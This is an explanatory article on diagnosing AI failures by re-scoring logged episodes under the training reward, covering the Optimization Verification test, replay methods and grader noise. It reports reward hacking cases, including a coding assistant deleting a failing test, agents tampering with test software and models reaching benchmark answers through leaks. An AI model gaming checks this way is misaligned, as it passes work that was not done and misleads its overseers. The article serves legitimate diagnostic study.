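# Re-scoring AI failures under the reward used in training

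## What re-scoring a failure means and what it can answer

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and, in the later stages of their training, large language models all learn this way. Systems trained this way sometimes misbehave. For example, a coding assistant might delete a test it could not pass, or a flying robot might land hard enough to break a leg. Re-scoring such a failure means applying the scoring rule from training to the record of what the system did, so that an investigator can see whether the misbehaviour scores well.

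The result of re-scoring affects what developers should fix. If the bad behaviour scores higher than good behaviour would have, further training under the same reward will tend to entrench it, so developers have to change the reward. If it scores lower, the problem is more likely in what the system learned.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

Researchers call the trained system a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing outputs or actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt, according to the RLHF Book's *Definitions* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of a policy on one task, including all its inputs, outputs and actions. In much work on language models, an episode is very short. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human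 Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. An agent that repairs software may need hundreds of steps, and its episode includes every command and every response from the machine.

The *training reward* is the whole scoring rule that training used, with all its components. These components come in three kinds.

A *programmed reward* is fixed code, such as a test suite, an answer check or a simulator's scoring rule. Ackermann and colleagues describe a typical one for mathematics problems, which adds a term for whether the final answer matches the known solution to a term for whether the answer appears in the required format.

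A *reward model* is a neural network that developers train on judgements of quality, usually human preferences, because nobody can write down a rule for, say, a good summary.

An *LLM grader* is a language model that developers prompt with instructions or a rubric, and with the correct answer if there is one. It is useful when a correct answer can take many forms, as with a proof.

Large developers mix several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model, describes a reward system that combines rule-based functions, reward models that score outcomes, and "generative" reward models, which are language models that write evaluations, much like LLM graders. According to the report, the rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express, while the generative models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. An investigator who re-runs only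 the rules on an episode from such a system has computed one component of the training reward, and the missing components could reverse the result.

Reward models need a closer look, because the way they learn limits what their scores mean. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people which reply they prefer. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring reply $a$ to reply $b$ on prompt $x$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

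$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$ over all the pairs, where $a$ is the reply people chose. If the network scores the preferred reply two points higher, that pair contributes a loss of about 0.13. If it scores the preferred reply two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the pair has a much larger effect on the network's parameters.

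The formula depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all of those scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward model's score of 4.2 for a failed episode is therefore uninformative on its own, and it can't be compared with a 3.1 on another prompt. The investigator needs a second, acceptable episode on the same task to calculate the *score gap*, which is the failure's score minus the acceptable episode's score.

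Reinforcement learning also works on differences. In the variant that Ackermann and colleagues use, the policy writes several replies to one prompt, the reward scores each of them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the reply's *advantage*. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage's size. A reply that scores 6 therefore becomes less probable if its group averages 8, but more probable if its group averages 3.

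### Two explanations for a failure

A re-score helps distinguish two explanations for a failure. *Reward hacking* is earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Goal misgeneralization* is competently pursuing a wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as doing well by the proxy reward used in training but poorly by the true reward, which would capture what people wanted.

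*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, illustrates reward hacking with a household robot. The robot's designers want a clean house with everything where it belongs, but they reward it for minimising visible clutter. The robot could then stuff things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. Re-scored under this reward, that episode should do about as well as proper tidying, because the clutter is equally invisible in both.

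A failure caused by goal misgeneralization, by contrast, can score low under the training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while accumulating negative reward. The reward was correctly specified, since it had always favoured only the correct order, so the failed episode scores far below a correct one.

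A low score does not prove goal misgeneralization, because an ordinary breakdown of ability also scores below a correct run. When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This kind of failure still scores better than following the anti-expert, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill requires looking at the agent's behaviour.

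### The Optimization Verification test

The comparison behind re-scoring is older than today's language models. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a handbook for engineers, calls it the "Optimization Verification test". In Ng's first example, a speech recognition program scores candidate sentences and uses an approximate search to find the one with the highest score. Somebody says "I love machine learning" and the program outputs "I love robots". Either the search missed the correct sentence even though it had the higher score, or the scoring was wrong and gave "I love robots" the higher score. Engineers who guess which it was can waste months. Ng advises computing the scores of both sentences to see which is higher.

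His reinforcement learning example is a helicopter that must land with its engine off, a manoeuvre that pilots call autorotation. The reward has to trade off how bumpy the landing is, how close it comes to the intended spot and how rough the ride down is for passengers. After training, the computer's landings are bumpier than a human pilot's and look less safe. Write $T_{\text{human}}$ for the pilot's flight and $T_{\text{out}}$ for the computer's. The test is whether

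$$R(T_{\text{human}}) > R(T_{\text{out}}).$$

If the reward scores the better flight higher, the learning algorithm has failed to find that flight, so Ng recommends work on the algorithm. Otherwise, the reward is at fault. A tie also counts against the reward, because a reward that scores a good and a bad landing equally does not push training toward the good one.

Some invented numbers show both cases. Suppose the pilot lands 3 metres from the target with a bump rating of 1, and the computer lands half a metre from the target with a bump rating of 4. Everyone who watches prefers the pilot's landing. Two candidate rewards both start from 100 points and differ only in their penalties:

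| | Reward A: minus 4 per metre, minus 10 per bump point | Reward B: minus 12 per metre, minus 5 per bump point |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's landing | 78 | 59 |
| Computer's landing | 58 | 74 |
| Score gap (computer minus pilot) | −20 | +15 |

Under reward A, the computer scored 20 points less than it could have, and longer training or better exploration might recover those points. Under reward B, the computer is doing what the reward encourages. A stronger learning algorithm would probably make things worse by accepting even more bumps to gain a few centimetres of accuracy, so the designers should change the penalties instead.

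The pilot's landing need not be the best possible one. Ng asks only that it be better than what the system produced, and that is enough for the test. If any acceptable episode outscores the failure, the policy has not maximised the reward. If a plainly better episode does not outscore it, the reward has misordered at least one pair. This helps in practice because nobody knows what an optimal software repair looks like, but a competent one is easy to find. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests another way to get a comparison episode, which is to edit the bad one as little as possible so that only the undesirable behaviour is removed. If the original still scores higher than the edited copy, the reward probably has a loophole.

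One pair is weak evidence, so Ng recommends running the test on every error in a sample and counting how many come from the scoring. If 95% do, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind on a production system. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, which pointed to the training for that personality. The investigators compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This is the second case in Ng's terms, and OpenAI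 removed the reward.

The same investigation also showed that re-scoring can miss a cause. The references to goblins had spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, where that reward never applied. An investigator who re-scored only those conversations, under the rewards that did apply to them, could have missed the connection. OpenAI found it by tracking how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and seeing the two rates rise nearly in proportion.

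### Two questions behind one score

People often use a single score to answer two different questions: what score the episode would have received under this reward, and whether that score reflects what the designers wanted.

The score that the reward would have given an episode is a fact about the reward function. Anyone who runs the calculation on the same episode, with the same code and network weights, should get the same number, apart from some noise if an LLM grader is involved. If the failure happened after training ended, the reward was never applied to that episode, so the score did not shape the policy. It still describes the reward, and it suggests what training on such episodes would do.

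Whether the training reward expresses what the designers wanted depends on how far it is from the true reward, which Ackermann and colleagues say developers cannot access. A correctly calculated score can therefore still be wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines published reward functions for self-driving cars, nine of which gave enough detail to compute a score for two simple episodes. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Any sensible person would choose the parked car, yet seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. These were programmed rewards, so the scores did not result from a neural network misreading the scene.

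The two that passed were not sound either. The paper went on to ask how much risk each reward would accept, by finding the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which the reward values driving and staying parked equally:

$$R(\text{parked}) = p\,R(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,R(\text{crash})$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reward gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −900 for crashing. It ranks all three in the right order. But $p$ comes out at 0.9, so a car that crashed on nearly one trip in ten would still score better on average than a car that never moved. Under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a policy could crash 2000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score better than staying parked. A reward can therefore rank the investigator's pair correctly and still be badly wrong about how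 much better one episode is than the other. When Ng's test points to the learning algorithm, it shows only that the reward ranks that pair correctly.

Reward models and LLM graders can also misjudge behaviour unlike anything in their training data, so a high score for a failure may have more than one explanation. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes an audit that sorts suspicious high-reward episodes into genuine reward hacking, judge failures, environment errors and overly permissive rubrics. Each problem needs a different fix, but all four can produce the same high score.

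### The procedure in order

1. Collect the complete record of the failed episode. If no usable log exists, build a *synthetic failure*, an episode that someone writes, edits or scripts to show the same misbehaviour.
2. Recover the training reward in the version that training used, with all its components.
3. Choose an acceptable episode on the same task, and check that people really do prefer it to the failure.
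4. Score both episodes and compute the score gap.
5. Decide how far to trust the two scores, especially if a reward model or LLM grader produced them and the behaviour is *off-distribution*, meaning unlike its training examples.
6. If the gap is below zero, look first at the learning. If it is zero or above, look first at the reward.
7. Repeat with other failures of the same kind, and count how many fall on each side.

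## Replaying a logged episode through the training reward

A training reward requires a fixed set of inputs, but engineers usually design deployment logs for other purposes, such as billing or debugging. Most of the work in re-scoring a failure is therefore rebuilding those inputs from the log. Suppose the coding assistant that deletes a test it could not pass was trained on a reward with two components: a test suite that ran on the finished repository, and an LLM grader that read the conversation. A chat log may be enough for the grader, but the test suite can't run on it because the log contains the command that deleted the test and not the files that remained.

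### What the reward needs and what logs lack

| Kind of reward | What it takes as input | What a deployment log usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer, the expected answer, the grading settings | The expected answer |
| Reward model or LLM grader | The prompt and reply, or the whole transcript, in the training format | System prompt, hidden reasoning, complete tool outputs, images |
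| Test suite | The files at the end of the episode, and the software around them | Nearly all of it |
| Database check | The final database and a goal state | Both |
| Simulator reward | Positions, velocities and contacts at every step | Everything except the actions and perhaps a video |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of database check for agents that deal with simulated customers. Its scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. The transcript alone is not enough, because the agent may confirm a booking that was never written to the database.

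Even logs from training can lack information needed to re-score an episode. NVIDIA's Gym, a toolkit for running and scoring agent tasks, has a command that sends stored episodes back through the scoring program. According to NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts*, the command needs one file with the model's responses and another with inputs such as the answer options and the expected answer. Many of the scoring programs leave those inputs out of their results.

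A real user's request often has no expected answer or goal state. The investigator then has to either write one, which makes the score depend partly on the investigator's choices, or reproduce the same misbehaviour on a training task that has one.

### Matching the format used in training

A reward model receives a single string of text, which the training code builds with a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The reward model's template can differ from the policy's, and an investigator who pastes in the conversation as plain text is scoring a kind of input the reward model wasn't trained on. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, may or may not have been included in the scored text, and it may have determined which reward applied. For instance, OpenAI's goblin-favouring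 reward applied only under the Nerdy personality.

Truncation can hide the misbehaviour from the grader. Suppose the training code kept only the last 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript, and the assistant deleted the test 20,000 tokens before the end. The grader's input during training would not have included the deletion. A grader with a longer window might well penalise it, but that score would not be the reward used in training.

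Logging software can also change the record. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several such problems that its developers fixed in October 2026. When the software compacted a conversation that had outgrown the model's context window, the task could vanish from the recorded conversation, so scorers no longer had the agent's instructions. Logged inputs and outputs could also change when an agent later edited a message. Images in tool results now disappear from the transcript if image logging is off. An investigator with an older log should check which version of Inspect wrote it.

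Many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a replay can go wrong by leaving it out or by including it. If the scorer received this text during training but the log lacks it, the replay's input is incomplete. If the investigator includes reasoning that the scorer never received, the scorer may penalise an admission of cheating that had no effect on the training reward. A summary of the reasoning is a different text, so the investigator should not substitute it for the original.

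The scorer also has to be the version used in training, including any bugs. The same changelog records that two of Inspect's text-matching scorers gave a perfect score whenever the expected answer was empty after clean-up. Re-scoring such an episode with the repaired scorer gives a more sensible score, but not the one used to train the policy.

For LLM graders, the version includes the model, its settings and the prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five different graders and found that the choice of grader alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Some of that spread is systematic. *QUBRIC* (2026) analyzed grading errors and found that the choice of grader sets a level of leniency as well as adding noise. A uniformly more lenient grader would leave the score gap unchanged if scores had no ceiling, but on a pass-or-fail scale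 it can remove the gap by turning a fail and a pass into two passes.

If the original grader is no longer available, for example because its provider has retired it, the best remaining option is to score the same log with several graders and report the spread as an estimate of the score the original would have given. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* gives sample code for scoring a log with several graders.

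### Three ways to replay an episode

**Re-grading the stored text** takes the least compute because nobody has to run the policy or its environment. A programmed check needs almost none, and an LLM grader needs one call per score. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, Inspect's re-scoring command uses the scorers, model endpoint and settings recorded in the log unless the investigator overrides them. It also runs code that the log names, so UK AISI advises using it only on trusted logs.

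The scorer can change between the original grading and a re-grade, even though the episode's text is fixed. Some scoring programs keep information about an episode in memory while the episode runs, and that memory is empty during a later re-grade. NVIDIA warns that the results would then be "silently wrong". In its software, each scoring program carries a label marking it as safe for re-grading, unsafe or unknown. The software won't re-grade with an unsafe or unknown program unless the user forces it, and it gives the forced output a file name that begins with "unsafe".

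Mixing up files is a more ordinary danger. NVIDIA's tool matches episodes to tasks by index number, never by file name or row order. For episodes recorded by outside software, it can also check a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool rejects transcripts that it can't convert without changing the scorer's input, such as those with images or sub-agents.

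**Restoring a saved state and running the checker** suits rewards that check files or databases. It requires storage during the original run, and later time to start a *sandbox* (the isolated computer in which an agent works) and run the tests. Inspect can save snapshots as an agent works. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* says these contain the agent's messages, the event history and chosen folders, but omit running programs, open network connections, memory, cache folders and anything the agent did to outside systems. If the agent left a server running and the reward checked whether the server responded, the restored episode will fail a check that the original passed.

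By default, Inspect deletes the snapshots when an evaluation completes successfully, meaning without a crash. This includes evaluations in which the agent cheated, so anyone who expects to investigate misbehaviour should change that setting in advance.

The checker should run in the same kind of sandbox that training used, whether that was the agent's old one or a fresh one. UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design* argues for a fresh sandbox on a benchmark where agents write code to reproduce research, because in the old one a script might work only because of packages, files or settings that the agent left behind. Using a fresh sandbox is good practice for measuring ability. But if training ran its tests in the old sandbox, an agent that had tampered with the test software there would have passed, and re-scoring in a fresh sandbox would hide this.

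Tests that depend on today's date can also give a different result on replay, and a correct program can exceed its time limit on a slower machine. Where possible, UK AISI's sandboxes report whether a command reached its own time limit or the sandbox stopped responding, so that scorers can exclude sandbox failures from the results. The investigator can check a restored state by comparing file hashes with the recorded ones, or by repeating a harmless command from the end of the log, such as listing a folder, and comparing the output.

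**Repeating the logged actions** in a new copy of the environment takes the most time and computing and is the most fragile method, but it may be the only option when nobody saved the final state. The investigator doesn't have to run the policy, but every command, click or motor movement has to run again. For WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, the reset before each evaluation takes about five minutes, according to AgentLab's *Main package for developing agents and experiments*. The reset is needed because an agent working on one task can change a site in a way that makes another task impossible.

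According to OpenHands, a framework for software agents, its action replay can give wrong results if any action is non-deterministic or if the starting state differs from the original. Both are common. AgentLab lists changed software versions, updated live websites, and pages whose language depends on the country. If an episode involved a call to a language model, the provider may have since updated that model without notice. On replay, a web agent that clicked the third search result will click the third result again, even if it is now a different page.

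In robot simulators, small differences can change whether a replayed episode succeeds. *Replaying/Converting Trajectories*, a manual page for the ManiSkill simulator, notes that the same random seed gives different starting positions on a CPU and on a GPU, and that repeating actions can fail on tasks that need precision or involve moving objects. *ManiSkill ↔ MetaSim / SAPIEN3 integration (native 1:1)*, from the robotics platform RoboVerse, describes a test that replayed the actions from 25 successful demonstrations of picking up a cube. The replay succeeded in 22 cases on RoboVerse and 24 on ManiSkill's own simulator. The developers traced the difference to discrepancies of about 0.2 millimetres near the edge of the goal zone, which are enough to turn a success into a failure when the reward has a hard threshold.

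Replaying from saved simulator states avoids the problem, because the software can place every object where it was at each step and compute the reward from there. ManiSkill's tool does this, but by default it leaves failed episodes out of the saved results and uses the first reward type that the task supports, which may not be the one used in training.

A replayed episode must be compared with the log at every step, because every step after a divergence belongs to a different episode. AgentLab can re-run an old study with the language model's stored responses and display the differences between the old and new prompts. RoboVerse's *Replayable episodes* describes a stricter check, which compares the full physical state after each action. If the replay drifts, the check lists the files and software packages that have changed since the recording. It rejects comparisons between runs that use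 different simulators or time steps. A 30-step robot arm episode replayed this way with no deviation.

When the replay diverges, the investigator can still score the part before the divergence if the reward scores each step. If the reward scores only the outcome, the replay has failed, and the investigator should leave its score out of the results.

### Re-scoring is different from re-running the agent

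Repeating the logged actions keeps the policy's choices fixed, whereas re-running the agent generates new ones. Because the policy's outputs are partly random, the agent may not misbehave the second time. Re-running is a good way to learn how often a failure happens or whether it persists when the task changes, but the resulting score applies only to the new episode, so an investigator can't use it to determine how the reward would have scored the original.

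Anthropic did something close to each on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that require searching the web. In March 2026 an improved detection pipeline flagged answers that Anthropic's models had reached through unintended solutions. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine newly flagged answers in the best single-agent result as wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. For the multi-agent result, it reran 11 flagged questions with the leaks removed, and 5 remained correct. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records the same treatment, with three answers re-marked as wrong and 8 of 11 rerun questions still correct.

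If Anthropic had re-marked all 22 multi-agent answers as wrong, it would have denied credit for 13 questions that the models could answer without the leaks. The re-runs measured that ability, which a benchmark is meant to measure.

BrowseComp was a benchmark here, not a training reward, so neither correction shows what training encouraged. If it had been a training reward, the original marks would have mattered most. The flagged answers had passed, so the scoring rule gave full credit to answers reached through a leak. Re-marking them under a better rule hides that evidence, so an investigator should keep the old score beside any new one, as Inspect does by default when it re-scores a log.

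Changing the episode and the scorer together makes the result hard to interpret. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which training raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795, as measured by the grader that supplied the reward. To test how much this gain depended on the grader, the researchers generated new responses and scored them with a different grader. This time the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a gain of 0.023 instead of 0.039. They acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the grader's effect because the responses also changed. Scoring the stored responses with the second grader would have isolated that effect.

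### The control that comes first

Before scoring any failure, the investigator should re-score training episodes whose rewards the training run recorded, and check that the new scores match the recorded ones. If they don't, the replay has an error that would also affect the failure's score.

A few dozen episodes are usually enough if they are varied. They should include high and low rewards, very long transcripts that the training code had to truncate, runs that hit a time limit, and cases in which each component of the reward made a difference. The replay should reproduce the raw reward, not the advantage. A programmed reward should match exactly, apart from timeouts and other known randomness, and a reward model should match up to small rounding differences. An LLM grader may give the same episode a different verdict the second time, so the investigator compares averages across episodes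 and looks for a consistent shift.

The pattern of mismatches often points to the cause. If every score is off by the same amount, a component such as a length penalty or a formatting bonus is probably missing. If only the scores for long episodes are off, the likely cause is truncation.

A few zeros among otherwise matching scores may come from failed grader calls. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's answer-extraction scorers mark the model's output wrong when it lacks an answer in the required form, but when the grader's output is unreadable, Inspect records no score and leaves the sample out of the average. Training code may have handled unreadable grader output differently, for example by giving a zero, and the replay has to copy whatever it did.

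Explaining a mismatch takes good records. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of how hardware and settings affect a type of language model, the saved files did not always record numerical precision. Batch size also varied between 1 and 32 in three sets of older results, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they meant to study.

The control can also find errors in the original run. RoboVerse's developers replayed recorded demonstrations in a fresh process and found that their collection software had been dropping steps. Whenever one simulated robot reset, the software failed to record the steps the others took.

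A replay that reproduces the recorded rewards on training logs may still fail on a deployment log, which has fewer fields. To test this, one can take a training episode with a known reward, remove the fields that the deployment log lacks, rebuild the episode with the same code that will rebuild the failure, and score it again. Any change in the score shows how much the missing fields affect the result.

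Outside auditors often have no recorded rewards to compare with. They can still describe how a candidate reward scores the failure, but they can't show that the developer used that reward.

### Measuring the scorer's noise

Even a perfect replay can give a different score each time, partly because computers round the result of every addition. The order of the additions therefore affects the last digits, and GPU code changes that order depending on how many requests it processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, with identifying this in 2025 as the main reason that language models' outputs vary even at temperature 0, the setting that removes random sampling.

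The effect depends heavily on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the predicted probability of the same token fluctuates across 40 combinations of model, test set and number of GPUs. The fluctuation was about 4.5 to 11 times as large in BF16, a common 16-bit format, as in FP16, which stores more digits. These shifts rarely matter for a clear verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found them negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where a grader's borderline verdicts lie. A reward model that computes its score in a single pass has only this kind of noise, and scoring the episode at several batch sizes will show how large it is.

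LLM graders that sample their output vary more, and how much they vary depends heavily on the task. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when 10 fixed episodes were graded 10 times each, repeated verdicts on the rubric items agreed at a rate of 98.3%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had several models judge answers to open-ended questions three times, and the most consistent model gave the same judgement all three times in 61.3% of cases. The investigator therefore has to measure the noise for each new grader and task.

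Suppose a grader passes the failed episode with probability 0.7 and an acceptable one with probability 0.9. The true score gap is −0.2, so the acceptable episode scores higher on average. But if the investigator grades each episode once, the failed episode will score lower only 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). The two will tie 66% of the time, and the failed episode will score higher 7% of the time. Since the investigator treats a tie as evidence against the reward, grading each episode once would lead to the wrong explanation 73% of the time.

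Averaging helps. With $K$ independent gradings of each episode, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_f(1-q_f)+q_a(1-q_a)}{K}},$$

where $q_f$ and $q_a$ are the pass probabilities of the failure and the acceptable episode. Ten gradings each give a standard error of 0.17, nearly as large as the gap itself. A hundred bring it down to 0.055, which is enough to be confident of the sign.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, studied the same problem during training, where an LLM grader checks each response against a list of criteria. They point out that a single verdict per response can't separate real differences between responses from the grader's inconsistency. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, more than 40% of the criteria's training signals were unstable under repeated grading. The benefit of repetition levelled off at five verdicts per response, but those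 experiments used thousands of conversations with 16 responses each, so a diagnosis based on one pair of episodes needs more than five.

Yin and colleagues found that setting the grader's temperature to 0, so that it always takes the most probable token, made its judgements steadier, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% compared with its high-effort setting. If training sampled the grader's output, temperature 0 also changes the scorer, because the quantity to estimate is the average score under sampling.

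A grader's verdicts can also vary with the wording of its prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models as graders with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They gave each item to the grader four times, twice with each wording, and subtracted how often its answers differed under the same wording from how often they differed across wordings. If a grader's answers matched on 96% of items under the same wording and 88% across wordings, the loss from rewording would be 8 points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, roughly three times the next largest, came when graders rated summaries from one to five instead of choosing between two options. The researchers don't interpret the difference when a grader's answers match less than 90% of the time under the same wording,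 because such a grader has little agreement left to lose and can look less sensitive to rewording than it is.

More repetitions don't remove this effect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts, each tried 20 times on 10 questions, produced different majority verdicts for several of the questions. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast for graders of tool-using agents. Changing the temperature moved one grader's agreement with the correct labels by at most 0.6 percentage points, while replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered it by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Replacing the rubric is more than a trivial rewording, though, and the size of its effect differed for a second pairing of grader and agent. On hard queries, even the direction differed. The 0.6-point figure is also an average over 3,771 records, so it can stay small even if individual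 verdicts flip in both directions.

Four or five trivial rewordings of the grader's prompt, with ten or more gradings each, will show whether the score gap between the two episodes keeps its sign. The original wording defines the training reward, so the average under that wording is the result to report, along with the range under the others. If the sign changes between wordings, which episode scores higher depends on incidental phrasing, and a developer who edits the prompt for an unrelated reason could reverse the order.

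## Re-scoring when the reward is a program

A programmed reward normally gives the same episode the same score every time, so an investigator usually needs to score each episode only once. The investigator can also read the code and find the line that produced the score, which is impossible with a neural network.

The failure can score lower than, higher than, or the same as acceptable behaviour. Ties are common because many of these programs return only 0 or 1.

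### When the failure scores low

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reliably reached the end.

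The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

Such an episode scores 0 because the agent never touched the coin. An episode on the same level in which the agent collects the coin scores 10, so the score gap is −10. The reward ranks the two correctly, so the fault is in what the agent learned. Consistent with this, the agent became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels and left the reward unchanged.

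A single level can mislead because the agent sometimes picks up a coin that happens to be on its route. That episode scores 10 even if the agent was only heading right. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would bump into an invisible coin, and used this rate as a baseline.

The training method used a second neural network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given point in the game. An investigator might be tempted to use the critic instead of the reward program because it gives a number for any screen, but would then have given the failed run a good score and wrongly blamed the reward. When Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

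### Adding a score for the suspected goal

In CoinRun, an agent scores 0 whether it dies, gets stuck or runs past the coin. An investigator can tell a lost skill from a wrong goal by writing the suspected wrong goal as a second reward program and scoring the same policy under both programs.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. They never trained on the second score. In most training levels, the true goal and the suspected one required the same behaviour, for example because the cheese was in the corner. In the rest, which they call "distinguishing" levels, the two goals usually required different behaviour. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested each policy on 256 distinguishing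 levels.

| Maze | Training reward | Second score | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for first reaching the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | Average number of keys carried | About 10% |

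With fewer distinguishing levels than this, ordinary training produced policies that scored poorly on those levels under the training reward but well under the second score. They also did well on the levels where the goals agreed. A mouse that could no longer find its way through a maze would have scored poorly under both programs, so the high second score is evidence that the mouse could still navigate but was going to the wrong place.

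The dish maze gives the cleanest comparison, because an episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. If the cheese and the dish are apart, the mouse can earn a point under only one of the two programs. The keys maze gives the weakest comparison, because the researchers found it hard to write down the suspected goal and counted keys instead. No level in that test had more than three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

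To compute the second score, an investigator has to guess which unintended goal the agent was pursuing, and more than one guess may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which favours "move right". A low second score means either that the agent lost the skill or that the investigator guessed incorrectly, so the investigator has to try other candidate goals before deciding.

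The main aim of Abdel Sadek and colleagues was to test a remedy based on *regret*, which is how far a policy's average score on a level falls short of the best possible score there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi') - V(\pi)$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ on that level. Regret is the score gap with the best possible policy as the comparison and the sign reversed. In these mazes a program can calculate the best score exactly. The researchers multiplied rewards by 0.999 for every step of delay, so if the shortest path to the cheese has $d$ steps, the best score is $0.999^{\,d-1}$. A mouse that starts 20 steps from the cheese can score at most 0.981.

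The remedy gave the policy more practice on levels where its regret was high. In the corner maze, when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training failed, but every version of the remedy produced policies that went for the cheese. The remedy worked less well when the software had to estimate the best score from past attempts. In the keys maze, one version that used these estimates did worse than ordinary training because the policy rarely reached a high score by chance, which made the estimates poor.

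The reward for reaching the cheese was the same in all of these runs. In the dish maze, the researchers could make the failure more or less frequent by changing how many times the dish's position appeared in the mouse's input. Ordinary training often produced a mouse that went for the dish when the input had six copies, but was fairly robust when it had one. This is further evidence that a failure with a low score calls for changes to the training levels or the agent's inputs, and that rewriting the reward would be wasted effort.

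### When the failure scores high

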